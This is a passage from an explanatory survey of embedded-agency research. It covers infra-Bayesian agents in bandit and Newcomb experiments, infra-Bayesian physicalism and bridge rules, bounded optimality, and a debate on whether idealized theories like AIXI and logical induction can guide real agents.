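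In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first working agent of this kind. In one test, the agent repeatedly chooses between two slot-machine arms. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism, possibly a hostile one, chooses the probabilities each round. The agent always pulls the second arm because it guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It doesn't switch even if the first arm has paid better so far, since an adversary could be using those payments as bait. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over these ranges would also pull the second arm.

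An agent that considers only the worst case can abandon its own plans. Suppose it is about to see a fair coin toss and has two models of what it will earn. If the coin lands heads, it must choose between A and B.

| | Reward on tails | A on heads | B on heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 10 | 4 |

Before the toss, planning to choose A is worth $0.5 \times 8 + 0.5 \times 2 = 5$ under the first model and $0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 10 = 5$ under the second. Planning to choose B is worth 7 under the first and 2 under the second, so A has the better worst case. But if the coin lands heads and the agent then ignores the tails payoffs, the worst case is 2 for A and 4 for B, so the agent switches to B.

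Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this by keeping a number for each model, called an offset, that records what the model predicted on the branches that didn't happen. After heads, the first model has an offset of $0.5 \times 8 = 4$ and the second has 0. When the agent adds these to half of what it will earn on heads, it gets the same totals as before the toss, so it still chooses A. This resembles updateless decision theory, since the agent keeps to a plan that takes unrealised possibilities into account.

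Aryal and colleagues measured the downside of caution in a second slot-machine problem. In some worlds, the arm that usually pays better occasionally loses 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in such a world. When 99 percent of worlds were dangerous, it suffered a catastrophe in 4 percent of runs. A Bayesian agent whose prior put only 1 percent probability on dangerous worlds suffered one in 65 percent of runs, while a Bayesian with the correct prior did as well as the infra-Bayesian. When only 1 percent of worlds were dangerous, the infra-Bayesian agent gave up almost all the benefit of the better arm to avoid a rare danger. Its median loss, compared with the best policy, was 39.6, against 0.4 for a Bayesian with the correct prior.

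The agent also chose correctly in Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a large prize in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a small prize in an open one. But Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the predictor's accuracy and all the payoffs, so it had nothing to learn. The experiment shows that an agent can succeed by evaluating whole policies against a correct model of the predictor, and doing so doesn't require sets of distributions. Their design handles only small sets of hypotheses, and only problems in which actions have no lasting effects. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) studies how fast robust agents learn, and *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) studies how much computation they need.

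### Finding the agent in a physical universe

Basic infra-Bayesianism still places the agent outside its environment. Kosoy and Appel remove this separation in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. An agent like AIXI has to learn both the laws of physics and a "bridge rule", which specifies where in the universe the agent is and how physical states turn into its observations. They argue that needing this extra rule distorts the agent's judgment of which hypotheses are simple.

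For example, throwing a towel over a robot's camera turns every pixel black. This event takes few bits to describe from the robot's viewpoint, so a hypothesis in which the laws of physics change when the camera goes black is only slightly more complicated than one in which they don't. AIXI would therefore give it significant probability. A towel over a camera is a complicated arrangement of matter, so a program that made an exception for it in physical terms would need to be much longer.

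In the physicalist version, a hypothesis covers both the physical state of the universe and the outputs of programs, including the agent's own. An operation called the bridge transform determines which programs the universe is running. Roughly, a universe runs a program if its physical state depends on what the program outputs. A logically omniscient Bayesian can't apply this test, because it is already certain of every output and can't consider a different one. The physicalist version can, because it uses sets of distributions, which can leave the output open. The agent locates itself in the universe by working out where its own program is running and on which inputs.

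This also provides a kind of action counterfactual. To evaluate a policy, the agent considers the possibilities in which its program follows that policy. Unlike a standard updateless agent, it takes responsibility only for situations in which its memories are real, meaning that the universe ran its program on the earlier parts of those memories. Kosoy and Appel include this restriction because an agent that can't trust its memory can't learn.

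Infra-Bayesianism addresses embeddedness more directly than logical induction does, but it is less developed. Kosoy and Appel established its basic mathematical properties but no bounds on how much reward an agent loses while it learns. They also note that the theory places some odd constraints on what an agent can value. Wyeth finds it more promising than the updateless proposals because its goal is to invent algorithms with provably good properties. But he doubts it will be easy to show that such a theory describes a superintelligent system, which might have found better algorithms than its designers did.

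### Deciding what to think about

Most of these guarantees concern the long run. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that logical inductor theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task, and no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do. Oesterheld and colleagues don't expect any theory to show how best to use ten hours on a particular computer for any given problem. Their agent has to learn to bet evenly on the digits of π, and may bet badly at first.

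An agent with limited time also has to choose what to think about, which a logical inductor doesn't do. Its theorem prover works through proofs in a fixed order, and its traders bet on sentences whether or not those sentences matter to the agent's next decision. An agent in the Heating Up game, for instance, would have to decide whether a calculation was worth the heat it produced. One could add "think for another second" to its list of actions, but then it would have to estimate the value of thinking, which also takes time.

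The computer scientist Stuart Russell and his colleagues instead call a program boundedly optimal if it performs best among the programs in some limited set, such as those that a given machine can run. This definition accounts for computation time, since a program that runs for too long performs badly. But as Oesterheld and colleagues point out, it moves the decision from the agent to its designer, who generally has no easy way to find the best program. Orseau and Ring's framework has the same drawback.

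Wyeth thinks MIRI researchers set a very high standard when they ask for a theory of embedded agents that are also bounded. A complete answer would have to be something like the best program for every size of machine, and even an approximate answer would solve AI in practice.

### Are ideal theories any use to an embedded agent?

A commenter on *Embedded World-Models*, an illustrated version of part of Demski and Garrabrant's survey, argues that theories of this type can't guide embedded agents. Let $S$ be the set of strategies an agent could carry out in practice. An ideal theory typically recommends a rule $R$ that searches $S$ and follows whichever strategies have done best. But $R$ usually takes more computing power than anything in $S$. For example, Solomonoff's predictor combines all computable predictors and is itself uncomputable, and a logical inductor takes longer to run than the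 traders it combines.

Any good idea that a real agent can use, such as a preference for simple explanations, is already part of some strategy in $S$. The commenter concludes that $R$ only shows what one could gain by doing something impractical. A good strategy also doesn't approximate $R$ in any useful sense. A strong chess player may choose the same moves as someone who consults every player in the world and gives more weight to the better ones, but she does so without consulting anyone.

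Demski and Garrabrant reply to this kind of complaint by imagining a theorist and a programmer. The programmer objects that nobody could ever run the theorist's model. The theorist answers that the model is meant to explain something that also happens in programs people can run. But Demski and Garrabrant add that whatever makes a model impossible to run may also make it too unlike the thing it is supposed to explain. They think this happened with AIXI, because embedded agents face problems that AIXI doesn't face, even approximately.

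Another commenter defends ideal theories with the example of minimax, a perfect but impractical method for chess that searches every possible continuation. Searching only a few moves ahead and then estimating who is winning works well in practice. The objector answers that one can cut short many different ideal procedures, and a shared ideal doesn't explain why some shortened versions work better than others. He compares them to infinite series for π, which are exact in the limit. Ten terms of the Leibniz series, $4 - 4/3 + 4/5 - \cdots$, give about 3.04, while a formula that John Machin found in 1706 gives 3.1416 after three terms of each of its two series.

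The objection is convincing against theorems that hold only in the limit, since these give a programmer little reason to prefer one practical design to another, but it is weaker against the failures. A small program that never takes the ten lacks evidence about it, as a logical inductor does, and a security guard that learns from unforeseen thefts will learn the wrong lesson whatever its computing power. Some of the remedies also work on a small scale. Oesterheld and colleagues' auction could run on a laptop with eight simple hypotheses, and it would still make the agent test those that predicted a higher reward than it was earning. Its guarantees would cover only those eight hypotheses, which someone would still have to choose.
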